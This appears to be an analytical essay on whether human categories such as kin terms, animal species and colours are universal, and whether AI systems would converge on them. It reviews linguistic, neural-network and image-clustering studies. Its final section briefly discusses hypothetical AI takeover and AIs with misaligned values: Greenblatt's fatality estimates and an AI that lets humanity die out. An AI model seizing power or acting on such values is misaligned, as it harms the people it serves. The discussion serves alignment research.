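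To compare "Tuesday" with the Danish *tirsdag*, the researchers took the 100 words on their list that were closest to "Tuesday" in English, translated them into Danish, and measured how close each translation was to *tirsdag*. They correlated closeness in English with closeness in Danish, then repeated the process starting from the words closest to *tirsdag*. The alignment of the two words is the average of the two correlations, so it is high if the words that are closest in one language are also closest in the other.

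Among the 21 domains, words for quantities, times and relatives aligned best. Animals came fifth, social and political relations fourteenth, emotions and values fifteenth, and agriculture and vegetation seventeenth. Numbers, words for times, and kin terms such as "daughter", "son" and "aunt" scored between 0.49 and 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "sad" 0.32, and "feather" and "branch" only 0.12. When the researchers compared English with itself, using two different collections of text, the average was only 0.53, so these scores are not as low as they look.

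Alignment measures the contexts in which people use words, not whether the words apply to the same things. If it measured the latter, this result would nearly refute the gradient. "Beautiful" and the French *beau* align poorly, and the words closest to *beau* include those for "brother" and "father", probably because French uses *beau* to form its words for male in-laws (a *beau-père* is a father-in-law). The poor alignment is not evidence about whether French and English speakers find different things beautiful. Similarly, "feather" could score 0.12 even if everyone agreed about which objects are feathers.

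High alignment can also hide differences in what words cover. A word for an aunt will appear near words for uncles, cousins and grandmothers in almost any language, whether it covers both parents' sisters or only the mother's. The researchers also began with a fixed list of concepts and their dictionary translations, which largely set aside whether languages divide relatives in the same way. They attribute the high scores for numbers and relatives to these domains' tight internal structure. Close relatives differ along a few dimensions, such as sex and generation, which keep the words in similar positions relative to each other. This fits the earlier finding that languages build kin terms from a short list of distinctions, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the terms cover the same people.

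The measure's scores partly match human judgments, correlating at 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar 201 pairs of Dutch and English words were in meaning, and at 0.60 when the researchers averaged the words within each domain. Animal words also aligned better between societies that get their food in similar ways. Herders and city-dwellers may well write about sheep differently while agreeing about which animals are sheep. The study is therefore better evidence about what people associate with living things than about how they group them.

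Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, also used embeddings but found a link between concreteness and alignment, where Thompson and colleagues had found none. They sorted 10,000 words into ten groups by concreteness, or how directly we can experience what a word refers to through the senses, and compared the distances between all the words in each group across 35 languages. These distances were more alike across languages in the more concrete groups, with a correlation of 0.82. That figure describes ten group averages, so concreteness may predict the alignment of individual words much less well.

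They found almost the same pattern in 38,500 English essays by learners from 35 language backgrounds, which needed no translation. They attribute the conflict with the earlier study to that study's smaller, hand-picked word list and its use of only 100 neighbours. They also found that relations within a cluster of related words vary less across languages than relations between clusters. For example, words for the earth and the sun are grouped together in nearly every language, but their closeness to words about religion varies.

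Their result supports the gradient for ideas that are both social and abstract, such as democracy and injustice, but not for kinship, because relatives are as easy to see as trees.

In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) show that the measured similarity between languages depends heavily on which words serve as reference points. They used the same word list as Thompson and colleagues, with embeddings for 53 languages. The average similarity between languages was 0.33 when they described each word by its distances from its 100 nearest neighbours, and 0.42 when they used its distances from the whole list. It rose to 0.63 when they used 13 dimensions that brain research has linked to meaning, such as colour, taste, movement, number, emotion and social life. Random groupings of words into 13 dimensions rarely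 produced similarity as high.

The same team asked 253 speakers of eight languages to rate 207 basic concepts on the 13 dimensions. About 66 per cent of the variation in the ratings was common to everyone, and only 4 per cent was specific to a language. But the dimensions were chosen because human brains seem to use them, so they could be expected to bring out what humans have in common.

### Comparing what words refer to

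A more direct method is to show people the same things and record what they call them. Majid, Jordan and Dunn (2015), in *Semantic systems in closely related languages*, did this for containers, body parts, colours and spatial relations, with at least 20 speakers of each of 12 Germanic languages. Words for colours and body parts varied least across the languages, names for containers varied more, and words for spatial relations, such as "in" and "on", varied most. Because these languages share an ancestor, the study shows which categories diverge fastest, but not which ones separate peoples would arrive at independently.

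In *Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies*, Tjuka, Forkel and List (2024) recorded colexifications in 1,028 language varieties. A colexification is a case in which one word covers two concepts that other languages separate. For example, 255 varieties in 37 families use one word for both the hand and the arm. The researchers built a network of colexifications for each language family, found the clusters in it, and compared the clusters of 20 families using the adjusted Rand index. Agreement between families averaged 0.30 for body parts, 0.16 for emotions and 0.14 for colours.

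The difference between emotions and colours was too small to be reliable. An earlier study had found a reliable difference, and Tjuka and colleagues suspect that it disappeared because they used longer lists of emotions and colours. On this evidence, languages are no more alike in how they group colours than in how they group emotions, which counts against a gradient of convergence from the physical world to the social one. But the networks contained few links, and a shared word does not always mean a shared category. Many Atlantic-Congo languages of Africa use one word for the elbow and the heel, presumably because of their shape, though their speakers can surely tell the two apart.

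None of these studies compares the extensions of living kinds and kin terms on one scale. Researchers could do so by finding several communities that live among the same species, asking people in each to name the same animals and the same relatives in a set of family trees, and calculating one index for both domains. For now, the evidence for the gradient consists of rough comparisons like the one between Mayr's birds and Awajún siblings. They suggest that the gradient holds for birds and close relatives, but they give no reason to extend it to every living kind or every social category.

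### Features that occur together

Boster explains why some domains should produce more agreement than others. He starts from a choice that every language faces, between naming kinds of thing and naming their features. Suppose soils had six independent features, such as texture and colour, each with two possible values. Naming every kind of soil would take 2⁶ = 64 words, while naming the feature values, such as "sandy" or "red", would take only 12. It is much easier to say "red sandy soil" than to learn a special name for it.

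For living things, by contrast, naming the species takes fewer words than naming the values of their features. Each time one species splits into two, at least one new difference appears, and it usually matters only within that branch. The shape of a woodpecker's bill may distinguish it from other woodpeckers, but it doesn't help tell one fish from another. If every split adds one feature with two values, 63 splits produce 64 species. Naming the species then takes 64 words, while naming all the feature values would take 126.

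| | Independent features | Features that arise by splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Features needed for 64 kinds | 6 | 63 |
| Words to name every kind | 64 | 64 |
| Words to name every feature value | 12 | 126 |

A single species name stands for many features that occur together, which makes the species easy to recognize and remember. A species can therefore come close to being a natural latent. If the features were independent, there would be no correlations for a category to explain.

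The clean branching in this calculation is an idealization, because the same feature can evolve separately on distant branches, as wings did in birds and bats. Languages also name combinations of independent features when people need those combinations constantly. For example, the eight pronouns of Hanunóo cover every combination of three distinctions: whether the group includes the speaker, whether it includes the hearer, and whether it is as small as it could be. Boster considers such perfect systems rare outside pronouns.

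Siblings resemble soils more than birds in this respect. Sex and relative age are independent, so there is no natural reason to group siblings by sex, as "brother" does, rather than by relative age, as the Indonesian *kakak* ("older sibling") does. A society's expectations of elder brothers may provide a reason, but those expectations vary. This would explain why languages use the same distinctions for relatives but combine them differently.

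But the same account predicts that people should agree easily about some social groups. Boster borrows the term "entitivity", the degree to which something is a real unit, from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who proposed it in 1958 to distinguish real human groups from accidental ones. Members of a family tend to live together, resemble one another and share the same fortunes, while passengers waiting at a bus stop have little in common except their location. If Boster is right, the important difference is whether a category's features occur together, and both the living and the social worlds contain categories of each type.

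Atran attributes more of the convergence to the mind. He argues that folk taxonomies of living things are less arbitrary and vary less than groupings of materials or social groups, and that their ranked structure does not arise spontaneously when people think about substances, artefacts or persons. The two explanations are hard to separate because living things also have the most clearly branching features. An experiment could separate them by giving people unfamiliar tools whose features branch as those of species do. Boster's account predicts that people would arrange the tools in a hierarchy much as they arrange birds, while Atran's gives no reason to expect this.

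### Colour

Boster recognizes that colour is the hardest case for his account. Colours vary continuously and independently in hue, brightness and saturation. The spectrum has no gaps to mark category boundaries, so we would expect each language to divide colours in its own way. Until the late 1960s many scholars believed that languages did so, though they had little evidence.

Brent Berlin and Paul Kay came to doubt this during fieldwork, when they found Tzeltal and Tahitian colour words easier to learn than they should have been. Their graduate students then used colour charts to interview speakers of other languages around the San Francisco Bay area. People disagreed about where one colour ended and the next began, even within a language, but they agreed much more closely about the best example of each colour. In 1969 Berlin and Kay reported that the best examples in 20 languages fell into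 only 11 basic categories, and that languages seemed to add these in a fairly regular order. A language with three terms had black, white and red, for instance, and blue came only after yellow and green.

As with the Tzeltal plants, the conclusion changed when researchers counted something different. If they had scored whole categories by their boundaries, they would have found much less agreement. Focusing on best examples is reasonable, because the edges of a colour category are vague for everyone, but it gives colour an advantage that kinship doesn't have. A language could have the same best example of an "uncle" as English and still apply the word to many more relatives.

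Later work revised the order but did not overturn it. The Dani of New Guinea have two basic colour terms. Eleanor Rosch found that one covers light and warm colours, including red and yellow, and the other covers dark and cool ones, whereas Berlin and Kay's scheme would have made them "white" and "black". Some languages had categories that the revised theories did not allow, such as one for yellow, green and blue together. Researchers then surveyed about 25 speakers of each of 111 languages, mostly spoken by indigenous peoples, and showed them 330 colour chips one at a time. By 1999 the theory included five routes by which a language could add colour terms. Boster expects further revisions but thinks the evidence for a common pattern is much stronger than it was in 1969.

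Gaps in the light itself can't explain the pattern. In 1978 Kay and Chad McDaniel traced it to nerve cells that respond in opposite ways to red and green, or to yellow and blue. But later measurements put the axes of that system closer to cherry and teal, and to chartreuse and violet, so the explanation no longer fits the colour words. Boster hopes that a better one will combine the way surfaces reflect sunlight with the way human eyes evolved to use it. People can agree on colour categories without natural clusters to guide them, so agreement alone doesn't show that our categories match divisions in the world.

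### Efficient names for containers and animals

Languages might also divide a continuous domain in similar ways because some divisions let people communicate more with fewer distinctions. Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, extended to containers and animals a theory that had already worked well for colour names. On this theory, a good set of names minimizes

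complexity − β × accuracy

where complexity is the number of bits that the words carry about what the speaker has in mind, accuracy is the information they give a listener about its features, and β is the value of accuracy relative to simplicity.

When Le and colleagues applied a similar idea to kin terms, every way of grouping relatives was equally efficient for an ideal listener. The container study avoids that problem by taking into account how similar the containers are. A listener who hears "bottle" and imagines a slightly different bottle makes only a small error, but a word that covered both bottles and shoeboxes would lead to large ones.

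The researchers used names that Dutch and French speakers had given to 192 pictures of household containers. They estimated how similar the containers were from how 65 Dutch speakers had sorted them into piles. Dutch fell short of the best possible score by 0.16 and French by 0.18. The researchers also made 10,000 scrambled versions of each language, which kept its pattern of names but shuffled which containers the names applied to. The scrambled versions fell short by about 0.3 on average, and none did as well as the real language.

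Dutch and French container names also differed from the theory's ideal system in places. The ideal system separated the bottles that French speakers call *bouteille* from those they call *flacon*, but Dutch does not make the same distinction. Two related languages spoken by neighbouring peoples are also weak evidence of a universal pattern. Because the similarity data came from Dutch speakers, the analysis depends on the assumption that French speakers see containers in much the same way, though earlier research had found only small differences between the two groups.

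For animals, Zaslavsky and colleagues used the features that people list for various classes of animal to calculate the most efficient systems with two, three and four categories. The sequence resembled parts of the order in which Brown thought languages add words such as "fish", "bird" and "snake". His data came from 144 languages, but the doubts about their quality apply here too. The researchers think the result supports a view they attribute to Barbara Malt's 1995 review, *Category Coherence in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, that animal categories are shaped by both how animals look and what people do with them.

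The efficiency theory therefore gives no general reason for living kinds to converge more than containers or relatives. It takes as given how similar people find things and how often they need to mention them. Two peoples should arrive at similar categories in any domain where they match on both, and at different categories where they don't.

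## Whether agreement among people predicts agreement with artificial minds

The New Guinea hunters who impressed Ernst Mayr spoke a different language from his and had different reasons to care about birds, but they had the same kind of eyes. Separate peoples may agree about a category because of how the world is structured, or because of something that all people have and a machine lacks.

### How much agreement is worth

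We can use Bayes' rule to work out how strongly agreement favors one of these explanations over another. We divide the probability of the evidence under one explanation by its probability under the other, then multiply the prior odds by that ratio. The probabilities below are illustrative, not measured.

Call a category universal if it is natural for all minds, and human-only if it is natural only for minds with human senses, brains and needs. Suppose unconnected peoples agree about a universal category with probability 0.9 and about a human-only one with probability 0.8. Agreement then favours the universal explanation by

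0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 to 1

Someone who began with even odds should now be only 53 per cent confident that the category is universal. Disagreement would change their confidence more, lowering it to 33 per cent, because it favours the human-only explanation by 0.2 / 0.1, or 2 to 1.

Studying more peoples helps to rule out coincidence and borrowing, but it can't rule out a bias that everyone shares. If a quirk of human vision led one people to group two birds together, it would probably lead other peoples to do the same. Twenty peoples who each contributed an independent factor of 1.125 would together give odds of more than 10 to 1, but the possibility of a shared bias means that their factors can't simply be multiplied.

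A category may also be conventional, a custom that one people happens to have and another doesn't. The table adds this third kind, with a 0.2 chance of agreement, and gives all three kinds equal prior probability.

| Kind of category | Chance that peoples agree | Probability after agreement | Probability after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 0.9 | 47% | 9% |
| Human-only | 0.8 | 42% | 18% |
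| Conventional | 0.2 | 11% | 73% |

Agreement among people raises the probability that a category is universal from 33 to 47 per cent, but nearly all of the increase comes from making it unlikely that the category is a convention. Disagreement lowers the probability that the category is universal to 9 per cent.

The figure of 0.9 depends on the assumption that a universal category leaves people little choice. If Maxwell is right that minds draw on a stock of good abstractions, different peoples might choose different ones, as when English speakers group siblings by sex and Indonesian speakers group them by age. Suppose the chance of agreement about a universal category is only 0.6. Both results then reverse. Agreement favours the human-only explanation by 4 to 3, and disagreement favours the universal one by 2 to 1. So we can count agreement as evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis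 only if we have some reason to think there is just one good way to divide the things in question.

The pattern of agreement provides better evidence than agreement alone. In the experiments with Amazonian birds, people agreed less about songbirds, which have had less time to diverge. Suppose we would expect agreement to follow the clarity of biological differences with probability 0.8 if the categories are universal, but only 0.4 if they are human-only. This finding then contributes a factor of 2, and the combined odds are

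1.125 × 2 = 2.25 to 1

or about 69 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 0.4. People can only agree about differences they can perceive, and evolution tends to make old lineages look different to human eyes as well as differ in other ways. Anyone who thinks a purely human bias would produce the same pattern with probability 0.7 should end up at only 1.29 to 1, or 56 per cent.

### Whether enough data would make minds agree

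Humans and machines may form similar abstractions even though they start out with different priors, the expectations a mind has before it sees any data. In the LessWrong discussion of December 2021, Wentworth answered the objection that an AI would form human-like abstractions only if its priors were similar to ours. He accepted this in a technical sense but said that the data should completely swamp the prior for an extremely wide range of priors.

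Suppose two minds are deciding whether the birds on a lake belong to one species or two. One starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of two species and the other with odds of 1,000 to 1 against. If each new bird is twice as probable under the two-species theory, then after 30 birds even the doubter should favour two species by about a million to one, and the millionfold difference in their starting odds no longer affects which theory they favour.

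This reply is strong when a mind differs from us in its beliefs, but weaker when it differs in its needs. The K'ekchi farmers who divide soil into good earth and bad earth are not mistaken about soil, but a machine with no interest in corn would not adopt their division however much soil it examined. The bird example also requires both minds to collect relevant observations. A mind that heard the birds but never saw them would be updating on different data.

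Wentworth expects that people could use an AI's unfamiliar concepts, much as islanders who had never seen snow would recognize it at once if they visited a snowy place. He makes an exception for a system with enough hardware to use abstractions too large for a human brain, so his reply is least reassuring about the most powerful systems.

Data also can't decide between two ways of thinking that lead to the same predictions, because each new observation is equally probable under both. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies when minds that think in these different ways would still have a common structure. A transducer is a simple mathematical model of a world. It has hidden states, and each time it receives an action it produces an output and may change state. In one example, the output alternates between 0 and 1 unless the action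 is "stay". A transducer with two states can do this, and so can one with four. Merging pairs of states in the larger one gives the smaller one, so the two have the same structure.

Earlier research had shown that some patterns of behaviour have no single simplest transducer to which all others with that behaviour reduce. Cifuentes proves that tolerating small errors doesn't solve this problem, because some transducers with identical behaviour still have very different structures.

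The results are more encouraging for two restricted types of transducer, linear and predictive. In a linear transducer, the states are points in a space and each step is a simple transformation of that space. In a predictive transducer, the current state, action and output together determine the next state. Each type has a single simplest version for any given behaviour, and Cifuentes proves that, under certain conditions, small differences in behaviour produce only small differences in that version. Cifuentes suspects that neural networks favour the linear type because they store information as points in a space, but no experiment had yet found linear transducers inside modern models.

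Wentworth's reply is therefore more convincing about predictions than about categories. With enough data, very different minds should come to expect the same things. But whether they use the same categories depends on how they are built, and only experiments with actual machines can show how much.

### Whether AI systems represent things alike

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks with different designs, aims and training data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network represents each picture or sentence as a list of numbers, and similar items usually get similar lists. Huh and colleagues compared models trained on images with models trained on text. The more capable the language model, the more closely the similarities between its representations of captions resembled those between an image model's representations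 of the matching pictures.

Later researchers questioned the measurements behind this result, which had looked like good evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. One way to compare two models is to list the ten nearest neighbours of each item in each model and count how many appear on both lists. With 1,024 items, unrelated models would share about 1 per cent of neighbours by chance. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment, compare the whole pattern of similarities among the items.

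*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on the whole-pattern measures even when the models have nothing in common. Larger models use longer lists of numbers, which produce more accidental similarity when few items are compared. They also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so having more layers makes a high score by chance more likely.

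To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that pictures no longer corresponded to their captions, and recorded the best score each time. They set a threshold that shuffled data would exceed only 5 per cent of the time, and rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = (real score − threshold) / (highest possible score − threshold)

Any score below the threshold counts as zero. If the highest possible score is 1 and the threshold is 0.25, for example, a seemingly good score of 0.30 becomes 0.07.

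Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. It lowered the correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the share of common neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the image models, but the distances between items did not match more closely. Comparisons of language models with large enough video models gave a similar result. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

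The argument from cultures may need only the weaker hypothesis. Two people can put the same birds in the same group without agreeing on how different a hawk is from a duck. But neither hypothesis is settled. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove the trend in the whole-pattern measures, so convergence of the whole pattern remains an open question. It also notes that the original evidence came from shared neighbours, a much weaker form of agreement than the hypothesis claimed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

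The agreement about neighbours may also be coarser than it first seemed. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 items to millions, image and language models agreed less about a small, fixed number of nearest neighbours, while agreement between models of the same kind was stable. Image and language models still agreed as well as before about the nearest 1 per cent of items, but that is about ten items in a collection of 1,024 and 10,000 in a collection of a million. A robin's nearest neighbours might be other birds in a small collection but all robins in a very large one, and a caption that mentions only a bird on a branch gives a language model no way to tell robins from other birds. The models may therefore agree about something like "bird" without agreeing about species.

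*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, even if the convergence is real. It suggests, more modestly, that models may converge on the statistical structure that generates their observations. Those observations have a common origin because people took the photographs and wrote the captions, mostly about things of human size that interested them. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, shared pressures and data explain most of the evidence for both the Platonic hypothesis and natural abstractions. The models share these influences as the 20 peoples share the same eyes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had learned separately.

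### Image models that learn without labels

A closer parallel to the fieldwork would be to give a machine unlabelled pictures of animals and see how it groups them. If the machine had learned independently of people, its agreement with us would be far stronger evidence that our categories are universal than agreement from another human culture. Suppose the probability of a match is 0.7 if the categories are universal and 0.1 if they are specific to humans. A match would then multiply the earlier odds of 2.25 to 1 by 7, raising them to nearly 16 to 1.

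Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted (2026), in *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, came close to running this experiment, though their purpose was to save ecologists work. They used photographs of 30 bird and 30 mammal species from automatic wildlife cameras around the world. Their best results came from DINOv3, an image model that learns from pictures without names or captions. In each test, they gave it 200 pictures of each of the 30 species of either birds or mammals. They then reduced its representations to two dimensions and ran a standard clustering program without specifying the number of clusters.

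The program found an average of 33 clusters for the 30 bird species and 37 for the 30 mammal species. Markoff and colleagues scored the results on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores when each cluster contained only one species and each species stayed in one cluster. The average score was 0.943. The program set aside about 1 per cent of the pictures as outliers. If an ecologist had given each cluster a single species name, that name would have been right for 94.6 per cent of the remaining pictures.

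Half of the species had a cluster almost entirely to themselves. Many of the mistakes are easy to understand. The method often merged wolves with black-backed jackals, and the takahē with the Australasian swamphen, a related bird that zoologists once considered the same species. It split least weasels into those with brown summer coats and those with white winter coats, and red junglefowl into colourful males and drab females.

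The models trained on pictures alone also did better than those trained on pictures paired with text. Averaged over all the grouping methods, DINOv3 scored 0.817 and its predecessor DINOv2 scored 0.769, while the three models trained with text scored between about 0.60 and 0.65. One of these, BioCLIP 2, was trained specifically on images of organisms and their place in the scientific classification. Human names were evidently not necessary for finding the species. The names may not have hindered the other models, though, because the DINO models were also several times larger, which could explain their higher scores.

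However, people influenced this experiment at almost every stage. Markoff and colleagues chose species that varied in appearance and had plenty of photographs. A detection program cut the animals out of their surroundings, so the model didn't have to learn to separate an animal from the grass. Cameras also record much the same light that people see. Infrared night photography is a partial exception, and the model sometimes separated night pictures of raccoons from daytime ones. This is a small sign that a change in the senses can change the categories.

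The number of clusters also depended on the method. A different clustering program divided the same representations of the 30 birds into 256 groups. The representations supported many groupings besides species. Markoff and colleagues inspected 643 of the small groups the program produced for selected birds and mammals. In 165 of them, all or nearly all of the pictures shared a biological trait such as sex, age or coat colour, and in another 128 they shared something about the photograph, such as snow, night-time lighting or the viewpoint. One kind of group contained only the legs of camels.

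The number of pictures of each animal also affected the clusters. When it varied from 48 for the rarest bird to 4,145 for the most common, the original method produced an average of 415 clusters for 30 species. Requiring at least 150 pictures per cluster instead of 15 reduced the average to 36, but species with fewer than 150 pictures could no longer have their own clusters, so which species could form a category depended partly on a threshold chosen by a person.

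A harder test gave much worse results. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) tested older and smaller image models trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures of 1,000 kinds of thing. The models had to cluster 100,000 photographs of 10,000 species of plants and animals. Their clusters captured most of the information about an organism's kingdom, phylum or class, but never more than 10 per cent of the information about its species. For a collection of insects, the clusters best matched the rank of order, which separates beetles from flies.

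Human sorting shows the opposite pattern. In Atran, Medin and Ross's studies, people's groupings matched scientific ones better for generics such as oak and robin than when the researchers included higher ranks. But Markoff and colleagues' test, with 30 fairly distinct animals and hundreds of pictures, was much closer to a villager's task of telling local species apart than a test with 10,000 species and ten pictures of each.

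Experience probably explains some of the difference too. Lowe and colleagues left out DINOv2 because its training pictures covered the same subjects as all the commonly used test collections. DINOv3 may likewise have learned from many pictures of the animals it later sorted. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, since Mayr's hunters had also seen their birds many times, but it does suggest that a learner needs a lot of experience with a region's animals before it finds the same species as the people who live there. Some learning is necessary, since Lowe and colleagues got negligible results when they clustered raw pixels or the output of untrained networks.

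They also found that models given photographs of house numbers tended to group them by colour and font instead of by digit. This grouping was not the expected one, but it was reasonable. It would not help someone find an address, but it might be useful to a sign-painter.

These studies support a modest version of the first half of premise 3. Where animals are distinct and familiar, a learner with no names for them can find most of the same species that people do. But because people chose the species and took the training pictures, a factor of 7 would be too high. If we put the chance of this match at 0.4 for human-only categories and 0.8 for universal ones, it contributes a factor of 2 and brings the odds to 4.5 to 1. A system that learned from sound, smell or sonar would be a better test. One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* expects even minds with different senses to converge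 on many of the same abstractions, along with some peculiar to each.

### What tests of naming show

Tests of models that have learned from labelled pictures can show whether a machine can acquire our categories, but not whether it would have formed them unaided. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 openly available models that answer questions about pictures in words. Its benchmark, Bio-VQA, includes 100,000 pictures of organisms from ten broad groups. On average, the models gave the correct phylum for 72 per cent of the pictures, family for 38 per cent, and scientific name for 12 per cent.

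The score for phylum is less impressive than it looks. Half the pictures showed chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates, so a program that always answered "Chordata" would have scored 50 per cent. The models scored low on finer ranks partly because they had difficulty recalling names. They identified an organism's common name correctly 4 per cent of the time without options, and 64.5 per cent of the time when choosing from four.

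BioCLIP 2, the specialist model that did poorly at unlabelled clustering, gave the correct scientific name 54 per cent of the time, although it chose from a fixed list and had been trained on the collection the pictures came from. The best general model was correct 27 per cent of the time. Machines can learn fine biological categories when trained on them, but the general models that Rayeed and colleagues tested had learned the broad categories much better. Within a model family, larger models improved mostly on the broad categories.

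### Why language models are a confounded test

Language models are much more closely tied to human categories because they learn from what people write. A text that mentions a mother's brother, a Brahmin or a referee passes on a category that people had already formed.

In terms of the earlier calculation, a capable language model might match a human category with probability 0.95 whether the category is universal, human-only or conventional. The ratios are then all 1, so a match gives no evidence about which kind of category it is. For example, a model's correct use of "tree" and "uncle" is not evidence that either is a natural category.

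It also limits what follows from disagreement between cultures. If peoples group siblings in many different ways, we should doubt that an independent learner would invent the English word "brother". That doesn't show that an AI will lack the category, because the systems people build have read millions of sentences about brothers. The second half of premise 3 is therefore plausible for a machine that learns alone but wrong for one that learns from us, at least as a claim about which categories the machine can use.

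Failures to match human categories are more informative than matches, since language models learn from human text and could have picked up our categories there. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared the representations of more than 40 language models with categories from human psychology. For every model, clusters of its representations matched the human categories better than chance, and some fairly small models did better than much larger ones. But the representations hardly reflected people's judgments of how typical each member is of its category, with correlations below 0.2 for most models. A model might group robins and penguins together as birds, as people do, without treating robins as the more typical example.

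This could mean that the models' categories have a different internal structure from ours, or that distances between representations are a poor measure of typicality and the same models would rate robins as more typical birds than penguins if asked. Either way, two minds can agree on the members of a category and still organize it differently, as people in different cultures often do.

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) comes closer to comparing the living and social worlds separately. It compared language models with patterns of meaning in human brain activity, along dimensions such as emotion, socialness and animacy (whether something is alive and acts for itself). The match was especially weak for emotion, and larger models were little better. The models also diverged from people on socialness. The paper suggests that people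 understand social life through experience and interaction, which text conveys only in part.

The weak results for emotion and socialness fit the convergence gradient. But the match for animacy also seems to have been incomplete, and animacy is both biological and psychological, because knowing that something is alive often means expecting it to have intentions. The comparison also concerns dimensions of meaning, not which things fall into a category. A model could apply "grief" to the same situations as a person does while representing them differently from a human brain.

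We might reduce the confound by giving a system less human text. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) describes a model that learned words from the kind of sights and speech children encounter in everyday life. Its judgements of which nouns are related correlated with adults' judgements at 0.31 at most. But parents' speech already contains human categories, and the visual part of the model had been trained beforehand. A more independent learner of social categories would have to watch people's behaviour without hearing what they call one another.

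Another option is to test language models on cases that their training text does not settle. A comment on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a general version of this test, which is to train one learner on another's answers and then check whether the two generalize in the same way. Researchers could describe an invented society with unfamiliar rules about adoption and inheritance and ask both people and models who counts as a relative. Agreement about such cases would be better evidence of a shared category than agreement about familiar relatives such as aunts, but it would not show that the model could have formed the category on its own.

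### Whose social categories a model learns

If a system learns social categories from text, it may best learn those of the cultures that supply most of the text. Google Translate's mistake with the Javanese words for siblings may be a small example. The program may have relied on an English category, but the mistake might equally have come from a shortage of Javanese text, and one mistranslated sentence can't show how common such errors are.

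A proper test would describe the same family trees in many languages and ask a model what each relative is called. If its errors in Javanese, Latin or Northern Paiute tended to follow English groupings, such as a single word for both kinds of uncle, that would show one culture's categories had spread into the others. Random errors would suggest only that the model had too little text in those languages. To compare kinship with living things, researchers could ask the same model, in the same languages, which local animals share a name, and score its answers the same way.

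English groupings would have an advantage in such a test because people have written so much in English, just as a common bird formed more clusters in Markoff and colleagues' test because the cameras had photographed it so often. This advantage would not make English kin terms more natural than Javanese ones.

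## Which categories an AI would need in order to care about people

An AI that applied English kin terms everywhere would make mistakes about Javanese siblings, but it could still save a Javanese child from drowning. The fourth premise, that care for people depends on categories such as relatives, groups and roles, is therefore too broad to accept or reject as a whole. Caring about people involves at least four tasks, which rely on different kinds of categories.

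| Task | Kind of category |
|---|---|
| Picking out human beings | Biological |
| Following one person over time | Biological in ordinary life, partly social in unusual cases |
| Knowing what is good or bad for that person | Both |
| Respecting relationships and roles | Social, often built on facts about birth |

### Picking out human beings

Human beings should be easy to pick out. Our closest living relatives, chimpanzees and bonobos, look and behave quite differently from us, and both English and Indonesian have a word for all human beings and nothing else.

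An AI could tell humans from other animals and still disagree with us about who counts. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that treats nearly all living things as equally "people" and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. It would differ from us over a broader category than "human", something like "someone", which in some Amazonian accounts includes jaguars.

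Developers could try to avoid this by tying the AI's goal to the human species instead. But the AI might then protect a body whose brain had died. It would also have no reason to protect a person who had moved from a body into a computer, if that ever becomes possible.

### Following one person over time

An AI that only wanted there to be plenty of humans could let everyone now alive die, as long as others replaced them. Conservationists often treat animals this way, protecting a species without much attention to what each animal wants. A commenter on Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) had the opposite attitude to chickens. They loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not mind a future without chickens. An AI that felt this way about us might treat everyone alive kindly but let humanity die out.

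In ordinary life, a body is enough to identify a person. Bodies move continuously through space and change slowly, so a system that can track a cup across a table can in principle track a person from birth to death.

Future technology could make it harder to tell whether a person has died. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates how many people would die if AI systems seized power against their developers' intentions, so it needs a definition of death. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI turns them into extremely different people without their informed consent, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of the change. He doesn't count people as dead if they choose to continue as digital copies of their brains. By this standard, a system that only tracked bodies would wrongly count the first group as alive and the second as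 dead.

A harder case came up in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, in which an AI digitizes people without asking them, but they would probably be content with it later. Greenblatt was tempted to say that they had not died, but he called the question a mess. The disagreement is about which changes a person can survive and how much consent matters, so more facts about brains would not settle it. An AI would also have to recognize consent, and what counts as consent depends partly on social rules.

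### What is good or bad for someone

Drowning, hunger and burns harm people in every society, and an AI that knew only this could do a lot of good. But people also care about their reputation, their faith, how they will be buried and whom their children marry. A doctor who ignored these concerns could seriously wrong patients even while curing them.

An AI may not need a complete list of what is good for people. According to a comment on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, doing right by someone means doing what that person would mean by "doing right by me". If so, the AI needs the idea of a preference and a way to find out what each person prefers. It could then learn how preferences differ between cultures, just as it would learn how kin terms differ.

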